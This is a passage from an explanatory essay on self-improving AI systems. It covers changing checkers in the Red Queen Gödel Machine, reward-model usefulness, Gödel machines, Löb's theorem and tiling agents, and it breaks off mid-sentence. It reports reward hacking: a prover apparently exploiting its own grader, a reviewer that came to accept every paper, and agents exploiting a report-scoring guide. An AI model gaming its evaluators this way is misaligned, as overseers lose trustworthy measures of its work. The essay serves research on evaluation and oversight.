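With a checkpoint every 100 evaluations, the total could reach about 750,000. Doubling the budget roughly doubles the first total and quadruples the second. If each checkpoint comes after ρ times as many evaluations as the one before, the total for a budget of B is less than B(1 + 1/ρ + 1/ρ² + …) = ρB/(ρ − 1), which is 2B when checkpoints fall at powers of two.

The actual amount of computation is lower because the system re-scores an old agent only when the search returns to it, and it reuses that agent's saved work. But a bad replacement checker late in the run stays in use for a long time. The one chosen at the last checkpoint, at 8,192 evaluations, grades the final third of the run.

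### What the changing checkers achieved

The baseline in these experiments used the same kind of search without changing its checkers. The table shows the best agent from each search. For papers and proofs, which have no automatic test, panels of automated reviewers and graders judged the final work.

| Task | Measure | Checkers frozen | Checkers can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Held-out tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
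| Polyglot | Held-out tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Writing papers | Mean acceptance by four reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Writing proofs | Mean grade from three graders, 0 to 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding results are weak evidence of better agents. DeepSWE's held-out set had only 28 tasks, and the scores differed by two tasks, 23 against 21. On Polyglot, the scores differed by three tasks out of 166, although the search with changing checkers used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens.

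*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that the improver was editable on both sides of these comparisons. The comparisons therefore test the effect of letting checkers change, but don't show whether the improver became better at making edits.

The difference in paper writing is much larger, but one of the four reviewers came from the same run as the winning writer. Without that reviewer, the averages are 25.7 and 43.7 percent, so the advantage doesn't depend on it. The advantage doesn't depend on the longer search either. The best writer took 221.8 million tokens to find, but one found after 44.6 million already had an acceptance rate of 38.8 percent, and the baseline took 42.5 million to find its best writer.

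It is less clear that the papers were good. The strictest reviewer accepted 5 percent of the best writer's papers and the most lenient accepted 86 percent. All four ran on the same language model, GPT-5.5, and may share its biases. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the error this causes:

measured gain = true gain + λ × (rise in the original checker's bias).

Here λ is the share of the original checker's bias that the final judges also have. If a writer learns a style that earns 10 undeserved points from its own reviewer, and the panel shares half of that preference, the panel will overstate the writer's improvement by 5 points, even on new papers. Chen and colleagues also point out that an anchor makes checkers from different epochs comparable, but doesn't make the scores they give comparable. That is why Iacob and colleagues needed a separate panel to compare writers.

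In proof writing, the system's best prover outscored a hand-built prover for Olympiad problems only when the system's own grader was included. With all three graders, the system's prover averaged 4.33 and the hand-built prover 4.07. Without the system's grader, the hand-built prover was slightly ahead, 4.08 to 4.03. The system's grader gave full credit to 60 percent of the system's proofs, while the other two gave it to 40 and 45 percent. All three gave full credit to 55 percent of the hand-built prover's proofs.

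This pattern could mean that the prover learned to exploit its own grader's mistakes. But that grader agreed best with human grades on held-out proofs, so some of its extra marks may have been deserved. Human grading of the new proofs could settle the question. When the system's grader is excluded, the prover still leads the frozen-checker baseline, 4.03 to 3.60, but with only 20 problems that gap could be due to chance.

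### Did the new checkers guide the search?

In the DeepSWE run, the reviewer with the highest anchor score also accepted the smallest share of incorrect patches when judging new work. The benchmark's tests identified which patches were incorrect. This reviewer, the last of seven to take over during the run, accepted 21 percent of the incorrect patches it saw, while the first six accepted 82 to 100 percent.

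The last reviewer also rejected much more correct work. On 337 patches that both it and an earlier reviewer had judged, it accepted 47 percent of the correct ones and 19 percent of the incorrect ones, while the earlier reviewers had accepted 89 and 85 percent. Averaging the accuracy on correct and incorrect patches gives 64 percent for the last reviewer and 52 percent for the earlier ones, so the reviewer identified using the anchor was better, though still not very good.

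The system created its best coder before it had this reviewer, so the reviewer can't explain that coder's quality. Only three of the 11 replacements had happened by then, and the reviewers in use still accepted nearly everything, so their verdicts are unlikely to have helped distinguish good coders from bad ones.

Developing a reviewer may also have helped because it shares code with the coder, and Iacob and colleagues conclude that one edit can often improve both. On Polyglot, 90 percent of accepted edits touched shared code, slightly more than on DeepSWE. For example, one edit on the way to the best DeepSWE coder let the reviewer read project files and gave the coder a checklist of the task's requirements. Shared code is also a reason to freeze the current checker, since an edit meant for the coder could otherwise change how the reviewer grades it.

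Erasing old results clearly affected the search. In a control run that kept them, rankings of agents before and after a checker replacement had a correlation of at least 0.90. When the system erased them, the correlation settled well below 1 and didn't recover as new results came in. This shows that new checkers can't change the ranking much while their predecessors' scores remain, but it doesn't show that the new ranking is better. In the paper-reviewing experiments, checkers reached 95.0 percent on the anchor with erasure and 92.9 percent without it, a difference well within the error margins of about 10 points on each figure.

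The evidence against keeping one checker throughout is better. In one run, a fixed reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its decisions no longer distinguished better papers from worse ones.

### When a more accurate checker is less useful

That reviewer's anchor accuracy was 78.2 percent, but it gave the search no information, so accuracy on an anchor is not the same as usefulness to a search. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in language model training in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* A reward model scores a language model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy by the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order.

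Suppose a language model almost always gives either answer A, which is better, or answer B. Let p be the probability of A, controlled by one adjustable number θ through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average reward is p · r(A) + (1 − p) · r(B), and it changes with θ at the rate

p(1 − p) · (r(A) − r(B)).

One reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.99, and gives low scores only to nonsense that the language model almost never writes. It ranks every pair correctly, but when p is one half, the rate is 0.0025, so the training signal is very weak. Another reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and ranks the nonsense answers in completely the wrong order, though all below A. It is less accurate, but its training signal is 100 times as strong.

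In this example, the variance of the reward over the answers the model gives is p(1 − p) · (r(A) − r(B))². Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power −1/3, so a 1,000-fold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

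One experiment tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model's scores as the truth. Squeezing the true scores together without changing their order produced a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only 59 to 66 percent of the language model's own answers correctly. All the reward models used the same overall scale, so larger scores alone don't explain the difference.

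Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the training data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The exact figures mean little, because there were only a handful of reward models and the researchers had built one of them to show the effect. Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner, and it could fall as the language model learned to exploit their mistakes.

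The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses its checkers to select agents rather than to train a language model's weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal when a system just generates several answers and keeps the best. But an imperfect checker can have the same weakness whether it is used for training or selection. A reviewer may correctly judge 90 percent of a varied anchor and still accept everything the current agents produce.

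Other studies support measuring both accuracy and usefulness. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, explains that training pushes a robot towards the behaviour its checker misjudges, so a checker can agree with people on ordinary cases but fail during training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) adds that a single agreement score can hide serious faults and that the best checker depends on the kind of training.

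A more accurate checker can also be more useful. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) compared two reward models for training an agent that searches for information. Training with the more accurate one raised the share of highly rated results from 19.1 to 40.2 percent, an increase about 10 points larger than with the other. A comparison of only two reward models can't show how often anchor accuracy predicts usefulness.

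An evaluator can measure a checker's usefulness directly by running two searches from the same start with the same budget, one with the current checker and one with the challenger, and judging the resulting agents with evidence that neither checker produced. This takes much more computation than an anchor test, so it makes sense to save it for challengers that have passed one. Razin and colleagues found that different language models learned best from different reward models, so a checker that suits today's agents may not suit later ones.

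### A checker built from ten known cases

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged a changing checker by its usefulness, starting from very little fixed evidence. Their checker combines small detectors, each looking for one kind of fault. The system searches for combinations that agree with an anchor, a fixed set of ten cases. The search also uses the detectors' level of agreement on unlabelled work. A second anchor, not used in the search, serves as an audit. Meanwhile, the agent uses the checker to improve its own skills.

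The researchers also ran the same process with correct answers, or the best available scoring guide, in place of the evolved checker. On programming, database queries and report writing, the evolved checker improved the agent's performance on held-out tasks by 88 to 110 percent as much as these replacements did. For example, if a replacement raised the agent's score by 10 points, the evolved checker would raise it by about 9 to 11.

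Ten cases alone aren't enough to justify a checker. A checker that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so a search that tries 1,000 of them has about a 62 percent chance of finding at least one with a perfect score. The hidden anchor protects against this, as long as nobody repeatedly uses it to choose between checkers.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on the anchor, the checker became a detector that checked nothing meaningful. With the safeguards in place, the agent still found ways to exploit the scoring guide for reports. The anchor didn't catch this, but an independent judge did, and the researchers fixed the problem by adding one detector. After that fix, a judge that took the task into account preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77 percent of the pairs where it had a preference.

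### Adding cases that fooled the old checker

An anchor made from older work may not include the faults that new agents produce. For example, the human-written papers in the Red Queen Gödel Machine's anchor couldn't be used to test whether a reviewer was too lenient on machine-written ones. The most accurate reviewer from the baseline search accepted 45 percent of the human papers but 64 to 86 percent of the papers from the three machine writers in the comparison.

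Iacob and colleagues tried to correct this with adversarial cases, which are cases chosen because they may have fooled a checker. After each replacement, the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted formed a pool, and later reviewers earned credit for rejecting them. A reviewer's score became

½ × accuracy on accepted human papers + ¼ × accuracy on rejected human papers + ¼ × share of the pool rejected.

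A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.5, as does one that accepts everything. The pool changed which existing kind of reviewer won. The strict instructions that eventually won had appeared early in the search, but a more lenient version had scored better without the pool.

The winning reviewer accepted 32 percent of human papers and 29 to 31 percent of papers from the system's own writers. But it judged only 80 percent of the human papers correctly, compared with about 88 percent for the baseline's best reviewer. The test set had 50 accepted and 50 rejected papers, so these figures imply that the new reviewer accepted about 31 good papers and one bad one, while the baseline's reviewer accepted about 42 good papers and three bad ones. Nearly all of the lost accuracy came from rejecting good papers.

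Whether this is worthwhile depends on how good the machine-written papers were, which nobody measured independently. Every paper in the pool that the old reviewer accepted is labeled "reject", even though some of those acceptances may have been right. Equal acceptance rates show that the new reviewer applies the same standard to both groups of papers only if the groups are equally good. If the machine-written papers were much worse, the new reviewer was still too lenient with them. Human experts could label a sample of the pool, and the system could then reward reviewers for rejecting only the papers that deserve rejection.

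### What an anchor can't certify

Passing an anchor shows only that a checker handles the kinds of cases the anchor contains. If none of the anchor's papers contains invented data, for example, a reviewer that detects invented data will score no higher than one that ignores it.

Errors in the anchor's answers can also make the replacement rule choose the worse checker. If 10 of 200 answers were wrong, a perfect checker would score 95 percent, while a checker that repeated all the labellers' answers, including their mistakes, would score 100 percent. This matters most when checkers become more reliable than the people who labelled the cases. The answers used for paper reviewing were conference decisions, which are a very imperfect measure of quality.

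In a plain-language account of the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues suggest using the anchor as a guardrail rather than a target, and adding other goals. One way to do this is to require a minimum anchor score, which would prevent a large loss of accuracy, and then use usefulness or results on adversarial cases to choose among the checkers that reach it.

The anchor will sometimes need correcting too. When a strong checker disagrees with a recorded answer, people who don't know which answer came from the checker can examine the case again. If they change the anchor, they should score the current checker and all its challengers on the new version, because scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The system shouldn't make these corrections, because it could raise a checker's score by changing the answers. *VeriEvolve* (2026) notes that recent systems with changing checkers all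 keep some outside standard, whether a benchmark, a set of known answers, human judgement or a program that verifies proofs.

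## Requiring a proof before an edit is accepted

An anchor can test a checker only on the cases the anchor contains, but a proof can cover every case, including ones nobody thought to test. For example, a proof can show that a sorting program sorts every possible list, not only the thousand lists it was tried on.

A formal proof is a list of statements, each either assumed as an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A short program can therefore check a proof even if finding it took years. If a system accepted an edit only with a proof that the edit helps, a bad edit could get through only if an axiom was false or the proof checker was faulty, not by luck or because a reviewer had become lenient.

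### How the Gödel machine works

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-modifying system designed around this idea. A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. An ordinary problem solver acts in the world and collects reward, while a proof searcher looks for provably useful ways to rewrite the machine's code, including the searcher's own code.

The machine has a single life of T steps. At time t, its goal is to maximise the expected reward over the rest of its life:

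u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)].

Here s is the complete state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, and r(t) is the reward at step t. Time spent searching for proofs therefore counts against the machine.

The axioms have to cover everything that affects this sum:

- what each hardware instruction does
- the machine's initial code
- which inputs count as reward, and what computing and acting cost
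- how the environment may respond to the machine's actions
- the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability
- the utility function u itself

The machine can contain a full description of its own code without circularity, just as a program can print itself.

The searcher runs short programs that generate proofs and gives the simpler ones more time. In phase i, a program w with probability P(w) gets up to 2ⁱ · P(w) steps. A program with probability 1/8 gets up to one step in phase 3 and up to 128 steps in phase 10. These programs can add to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of logic or recording part of the machine's current state, so they cannot add an invalid step.

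Each candidate edit is a program called *switchprog*. The searcher looks for a proof of a target theorem about it:

u(run *switchprog* at time t₁) > u(carry on as before at time t₁).

The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If the machine finds such a proof early enough, it waits until t₁ and runs *switchprog*, which can rewrite all of the software. The proof only needs to show which utility is higher, without calculating either.

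### Why the same test covers edits to the searcher

Carrying on as before includes continuing the search, so the comparison counts edits the machine would find later. Suppose the machine would earn 100 units if it never changed. Edit A would add 10 units but delete the proof searcher. If the machine keeps searching, it will find edit B, which adds 50. Edit A is then worth 110 and carrying on is worth at least 150, so the target theorem for A is false. A version of A that kept the searcher would be worth about 160, because the machine could still find B. Accepting that version now would be better than waiting, because any delay loses part of the gain.

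The machine evaluates an edit to its searcher the same way as any other edit. A new searcher is valuable only because of the edits it will find and the time it will save, and both affect the expected reward. A proof that the new searcher is better therefore also covers its later edits, the edits those lead to, and so on. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the "meta-levels" into one. The machine needs no higher-level program to evaluate its searcher, and a benefit that takes a long time to appear still counts.

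By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, then any switch the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows because the machine chooses between switching and waiting, and waiting includes every alternative the searcher would produce later. If one of those alternatives made waiting the better choice, the target theorem would be false.

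The theorem shows only that an edit is optimal relative to what this particular searcher would go on to find, so a much better edit that the searcher would never reach doesn't count. This optimality also depends on the axioms, which can be consistent but false. If an axiom gives a robot's fuel tank a capacity of 10 litres when it holds 5, the machine may correctly prove that a long trip is worthwhile and then run out of fuel halfway.

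The result also holds only relative to the machine's utility function. The machine can replace that function only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the current one, so it keeps a badly chosen function for the same reason that Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents do. If repeating one simple action forever gives the highest reward, the machine may even delete its proof searcher to save time.

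The initial search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber proves that it takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program w that generates the required proofs, but the factor is about 1/P(w), where P(w) is the program's probability. If w has 20 instructions, from a language with 64, P(w) is 1/64²⁰ and the factor is about 10³⁶. The machine could start with a different searcher, and the optimality theorem would hold relative to that one. Schmidhuber also suggests adding useful theorems as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them.

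*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a self-improvement scheme for language models and proves that it is equivalent to a Gödel machine. The optimality theorem therefore applies to the scheme under the same conditions, including the need for a proof of benefit. The Darwin, Huxley and Statistical Gödel Machines do not require this proof and rely on test results instead.

### Good edits that the machine can't prove

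A Gödel machine accepts an edit only if it can prove that the edit is an improvement, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that every acceptance rule of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. In the argument, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Program q improves on program p if q scores 1 and p scores 0.

Running q will eventually confirm that it scores 1. But p may score 0 because it runs forever, and no procedure can list all the programs that never output 1. We can list the provable improvements by generating every possible proof in turn and keeping the ones that pass the proof checker. That list must leave out infinitely many real improvements, because if it left out only finitely many, we could add them by hand and have a complete list, which is impossible.

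This doesn't show that the missed edits matter. Schmidhuber replies that such results concern infinite classes of programs, while a real machine faces a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. He adds that if an edit can't be proved useful, people can't do much about it either. This second reply is less convincing, because people often accept an edit after it has worked in many trials. A Gödel machine can use trial results too, but only if it has axioms that connect past results to future rewards.

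### Löb's theorem

An edit that leaves a proof searcher in place raises a different difficulty. Schmidhuber expects that doubling the speed of part of the searcher, for example, would be easy to justify, but finding proofs sooner helps only if the statements the machine proves are true. The machine would therefore seem to need a proof that its own axioms lead only to truths, and a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 severely limits such proofs.

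Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic. We write T ⊢ P if T proves the statement P, and □P for the statement that a proof of P in T exists. T can discuss its own proofs because arithmetic can encode them as numbers. Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if P has a proof in T, then P is true" (□P → P) only when T can already prove P. This is surprising because □P → P looks like a modest claim that T is reliable. If T could prove it for every P, T could prove every statement, including false ones. When P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, □P → P means that T is consistent, so Löb's theorem includes Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

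The proof uses three facts about □:

1. If T proves A, then T also proves □A.
2. T proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
3. T proves □A → □□A.

It also uses a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "□S → P". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a self-referring sentence exists. Now assume that T ⊢ □P → P.

- T proves S → (□S → P). By facts 1 and 2, T therefore proves that □S and □□S together imply □P.
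- Fact 3 supplies □□S from □S, so T ⊢ □S → □P.
- With the assumption, this gives T ⊢ □S → P.
- But "□S → P" is equivalent to S, so T ⊢ S.
- By fact 1, T ⊢ □S, and so T ⊢ P.

### An agent, its successor and a button

Suppose an agent may press a button only if it has a proof in T that pressing it is safe. It considers handing over to a faster successor, which will search for such a proof and press the button as soon as it finds one. Before switching the successor on, the old agent requires a proof in T that the successor will do no harm. Let Safe stand for "pressing the button is safe".

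By reading the successor's code, the old agent can prove

successor presses → □Safe.

It needs to prove

successor presses → Safe.

The missing step is □Safe → Safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves Safe, in which case the old agent could find that proof and press the button itself. Otherwise, the old agent can't supply the missing step.

It also can't show that the successor will leave the button alone, because that would take a proof in T that Safe has no proof in T. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if T proved that even one statement has no proof in T, it would also prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out if T is consistent.

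The old agent could do the successor's work itself if there were only one button, but with a million buttons it needs the successor to find proofs it has no time to look for. To approve the successor in advance, the old agent would like to prove that □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every button b. But if button 417 is dangerous and T proves only true statements, T can't prove Safe(417), so it can't prove □Safe(417) → Safe(417) either. The successor would never press that button, because it would never find a proof that it was safe, but the old agent can't prove this.

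The old agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom □₀P → P for every statement P in the language of T₀, where □₀P means that P has a proof in T₀. An agent that uses T₁ can then infer P from the fact that its successor has proved P in T₀. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the added axioms are about proofs in T₀, not proofs in T₁.

The successor that uses T₀ likewise can't approve another agent that uses T₀ unless it gets the missing step some other way. If T₂ adds the same kind of axiom about T₁, and T₃ about T₂, an agent that starts with T₃ can approve a successor with T₂, which can approve one with T₁, which can approve one with T₀. The fourth successor needs a system weaker than T₀.

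Löb's theorem limits which target theorems the machine can prove. This doesn't contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which describes what follows when the machine has proved one. Some edits avoid the difficulty, such as one that saves memory without changing any later decision or its timing. The machine doesn't have to prove that its later decisions are good, because they are the same with or without the edit.

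### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper on tiling agents. An agent tiles if it will approve successors built on the same pattern, the way identical tiles repeat across a floor.

One of their approaches keeps the descending series of systems but stops it from running out. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that two of their constructions give an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. However, agents in the sequence still can't approve exact copies of their own reasoning.

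Endless chains of trust can also lead agents to put off a task forever. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to turn on a pump, and any day will do. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that the pump will be turned on that day or later. If today's agent fully trusts that proof, it can conclude that the pump will be turned on even if it does nothing now. Every later agent can reason the same way, so no agent ever turns on the pump. Agents need enough trust to approve obviously safe rewrites, but not so much that they can prove a task will get done when it won't.

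Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other approach, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same system. The system includes a number κ (kappa) whose value it leaves open. For every statement P(κ), it has the axiom

if κ > 0, then □P(κ) → P(κ − 1).

Löb's theorem doesn't make this system inconsistent, because the statement after the arrow is slightly weaker than the one inside the □. The axioms are also true for every value of κ. When κ is 0 they are trivially true, so everything the system proves about κ is true of 0. The axioms are then true when κ is 1, so everything the system proves is also true of 1, and so on.

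To use this, an agent tries to prove that its action will lead to no harm for κ generations. Its successor acts only if it can prove, in the same system, that its action will lead to no harm for κ generations, starting with the successor's own. Given such a proof, the axiom guarantees κ − 1 harmless generations. If the old agent can also show that its own generation is harmless, the total is κ, as required. An agent can therefore approve an exact copy of itself.

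However, the system can't prove that κ is greater than 10, or even greater than 0. We can see from outside that the guarantee holds for every number, but the agent can never prove that the next ten generations will be harmless. The agent also has to express its goal in terms of κ, which works better for avoiding harm for a period than for achieving something eventually.

*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the successor think but not act. In the button example, the successor would look for proofs and pass them back, and the old agent would decide whether to press the button. The old agent then has to judge only individual results, not everything the successor might do. But it has to take part in every decision, which loses much of the benefit of a faster successor. For a program that edits itself, the same idea could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

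### Approving a successor nobody can predict

The old agent might try to avoid the problem by predicting exactly what its successor will do. If the successor reads only proofs of up to a million symbols, the old agent could in principle read them all first, but it would then have done all the successor's work.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, calls the alternative Vingean reflection. An agent has to reason about a smarter successor in more abstract terms, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games and had good reason to believe that it would play to win.

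Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle either, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that keeping the same goals is harder when the successor is more intelligent than the agent that builds it. Approving an exact copy is therefore the easiest case, and parametric polymorphism solves only part of it.

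Löb's theorem can occasionally help an agent trust its successors. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* considers a chain of agents that can each quit, continue the chain or cause an explosion. If the agents consider continuing early enough, a proof that the chain continues would make it continue, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The argument fails if an agent has to consider the explosion first, and a method that depends on this order isn't a reliable basis for trust.

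### Trust based on probability

Another approach is to change the rules of reasoning that lead to Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. For example, a logic of knowledge usually assumes that whatever an agent knows is true (□P → P for every P). The paper presents two new logics that avoid this inconsistency while still giving a reasonable account of human-like knowledge and belief.

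Using probabilities is another way to avoid the problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Suppose □A means "A has a probability of at least 99 percent". If A → B and A each have a probability of 99 percent, the probability of B may be only 98 percent. The second of the three facts about □ therefore fails, and the proof of Löb's theorem no longer works.

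The best-known positive result comes from *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. It works like a market in which simple trading programs bet on statements, and it sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability that the algorithm gives statement φ on day n, and let m be a later day. The self-trust theorem is roughly

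Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p, in the limit as n grows.

If the algorithm learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 99 percent, it would now give that statement at least about 99 percent. An agent using this algorithm could accept a successor that presses a button only when the successor gives the statement Safe a probability above 99 percent.

The guarantee holds only in the limit, and the theorem doesn't specify how long it will take for the error to become small. It also applies only to later stages of the same algorithm, not to a successor that reasons differently. Even where it holds, small risks add up. If each of 100 button presses has an independent 1 percent chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful press is 63 percent. To limit the total risk, an agent would need something like the shrinking error budget used for statistical tests.

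Demski and colleagues study trust between agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent trusts a later version if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version, given the chance. Their agents use updateless decision theory, meaning they choose the response they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they would face.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, meaning a response to every possible situation. Every policy that involves self-modification has an equivalent without it that leads to the same outward behaviour. For example, a robot that plans to rewire itself could instead pretend to do so, and then behave as the rewired robot would have. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, the policy without self-modification is just as good, so the agent never has a reason to prefer self-modification. Demski and colleagues find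 this result unsatisfying, because every decision comes from a single calculation and no agent has to trust another.

Another version chooses one response at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose between a green and a red button twice, and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability g, choosing green is worth an expected 10g dollars and choosing red is worth 5(1 − g). It will therefore choose red whenever g is below one third, even though choosing green twice is best. Such an agent would benefit from modifying itself to coordinate better.

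Demski and colleagues can rule out such modifications by assuming that the agent has no coordination problems, but they acknowledge that this assumes away too much of the problem. They therefore try narrower assumptions, mainly that the agent expects to do at least as well by letting its later self choose the best response as by fixing any response now. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends the result to agents that misjudge their later choices. If the assumption is wrong by up to ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε, so the argument doesn't amplify the error. Full trust is still justified only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

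These theorems are about agents that have no reason to change, and they are less useful for evaluating improvements. Because rewards depend only on outward behaviour, an edit that produces exactly the same responses with less computation has no value in the model, even though saving computation is one of the main benefits of a better improver.

### Whether real systems will meet the obstacle

People who take the obstacle seriously often point to the number of edits a self-improving system might make. If it makes a billion edits and can accept a total risk of 1 percent, each edit can carry a risk of only 1 in 100 billion. Testing would take about 300 billion trials without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that an edit's risk is that low. On this view, only proof could give enough confidence for most edits. The obstacle is also a puzzle about good reasoning in general, since it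 seems wrong that a careful reasoner can't approve an exact copy of itself.

Critics reply that real agents accept edits on probable evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, for example, never have to prove that their successors reason correctly. People also routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, even though no method works for all programs. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, considers the obstacle important for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence. But the commenter would rather study systems in which one level of the learning process stays fixed, because it might be easier to prove something useful about them.

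The critics are right about current systems, which all have a fixed standard outside the code they can edit. But even if an agent accepts successors with 99 percent confidence instead of requiring proof, it still needs a reason to believe that a successor's own 99 percent judgements will be right about 99 percent of the time. How urgent this problem is depends on whether people can undo a bad edit and whether anything outside the system stays fixed. It hardly matters for a few hundred reversible edits with a human reviewer, but it would matter a great deal for a billion irreversible edits with no outside check.

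### Proving a property and proving a benefit

The button agents can avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem by proving less. Suppose each agent's rule is to press a button only if it has a proof in T that doing so is safe, and to switch on only successors that follow the same rule. The old agent then has to prove that the successor's code follows the rule. It doesn't have to prove □Safe → Safe, because the people who chose T have already decided to rely on its proofs. If they are right about T, no agent in the chain will press a dangerous button.

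This works because the edit only has to preserve a property. Programmers have used similar arguments to replace working proof checkers with new ones that the old ones verified. But the chain can never move to a system stronger than T, even if a later agent has good reasons to.

Demski and colleagues point out that a desirable property is unlikely to persist on its own, because everything used in the argument for it has to persist too. For example, if the successor consults a proof checker before every press, the proof must also rule out later edits that replace the checker with a program that approves everything.

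Proving a benefit is much harder because it requires axioms about the world. For an edit to a coding agent's improver, we might prove from the code alone that every new version must still pass a set of tests before it enters the archive. To prove that the edited system will fix more bugs, we would need axioms about which bugs people will report and what the language model will write in response. Nobody has axioms for this that are both true and detailed enough. For today's agents, the lack of such axioms is therefore a bigger barrier to a Gödel machine than Löb's theorem is.

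An edit can keep a safety property and still be useless, since an agent that never presses any button follows the rule perfectly. A proof that an edit raises a stated score doesn't settle the matter either, as an example in *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows. If each program has a time limit and the list of candidates is finite, an acceptance rule can run them all and find every one that raises the time-limited score. But the true score may still fall. With six tasks, three accepted edits could give these results:

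| Version | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 |
| After one edit | 1 | 5 |
| After two edits | 2 | 4 |
| After three edits | 3 | 3 |

Each edit makes the program solve one task quickly and stops it from solving another that it used to solve slowly. One could correctly prove that each edit raises the number in the middle column, even though the program has lost half its abilities. The paper recommends occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

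*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that proving an edit improves utility doesn't prove that it adds a new ability. An edit that halves a search's running time may be very valuable, but the search might still solve only problems the old version could have solved with more time.

An acceptance rule can require different evidence for different kinds of claims. For the improver edit, it could require a proof that every new version must still pass the tests, and a trial showing that the edited improver produces better agents than the old one. Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem accepts an edit that is provably no worse, but that proof needs the same axioms about the world as a proof of benefit, because "no worse" still refers to all future reward.

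## Two working cases from software: proof checkers and compilers

Programmers have used this kind of proof to replace working proof checkers. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a program that searches for proofs and checks them. Milawa starts with a proof checker simple enough for people to verify by reading it, then replaces its checker ten times, each time with a more powerful one. Each new checker takes over only after the current one has accepted such a proof about it.

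### Milawa's eleven levels

The first checker, Level 1, accepts only proofs made of very basic steps, such as the Cut rule, which lets you infer "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C". Proofs made only of such steps are extremely long, so each later level accepts some larger steps. Level 2 adds shortcuts for combining statements, and later levels add splitting a problem into cases and replacing expressions with equal ones. Level 11 works like a simplified version of ACL2, an established theorem prover.

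Before Level n takes over, the level below it must accept a proof of Level n's fidelity:

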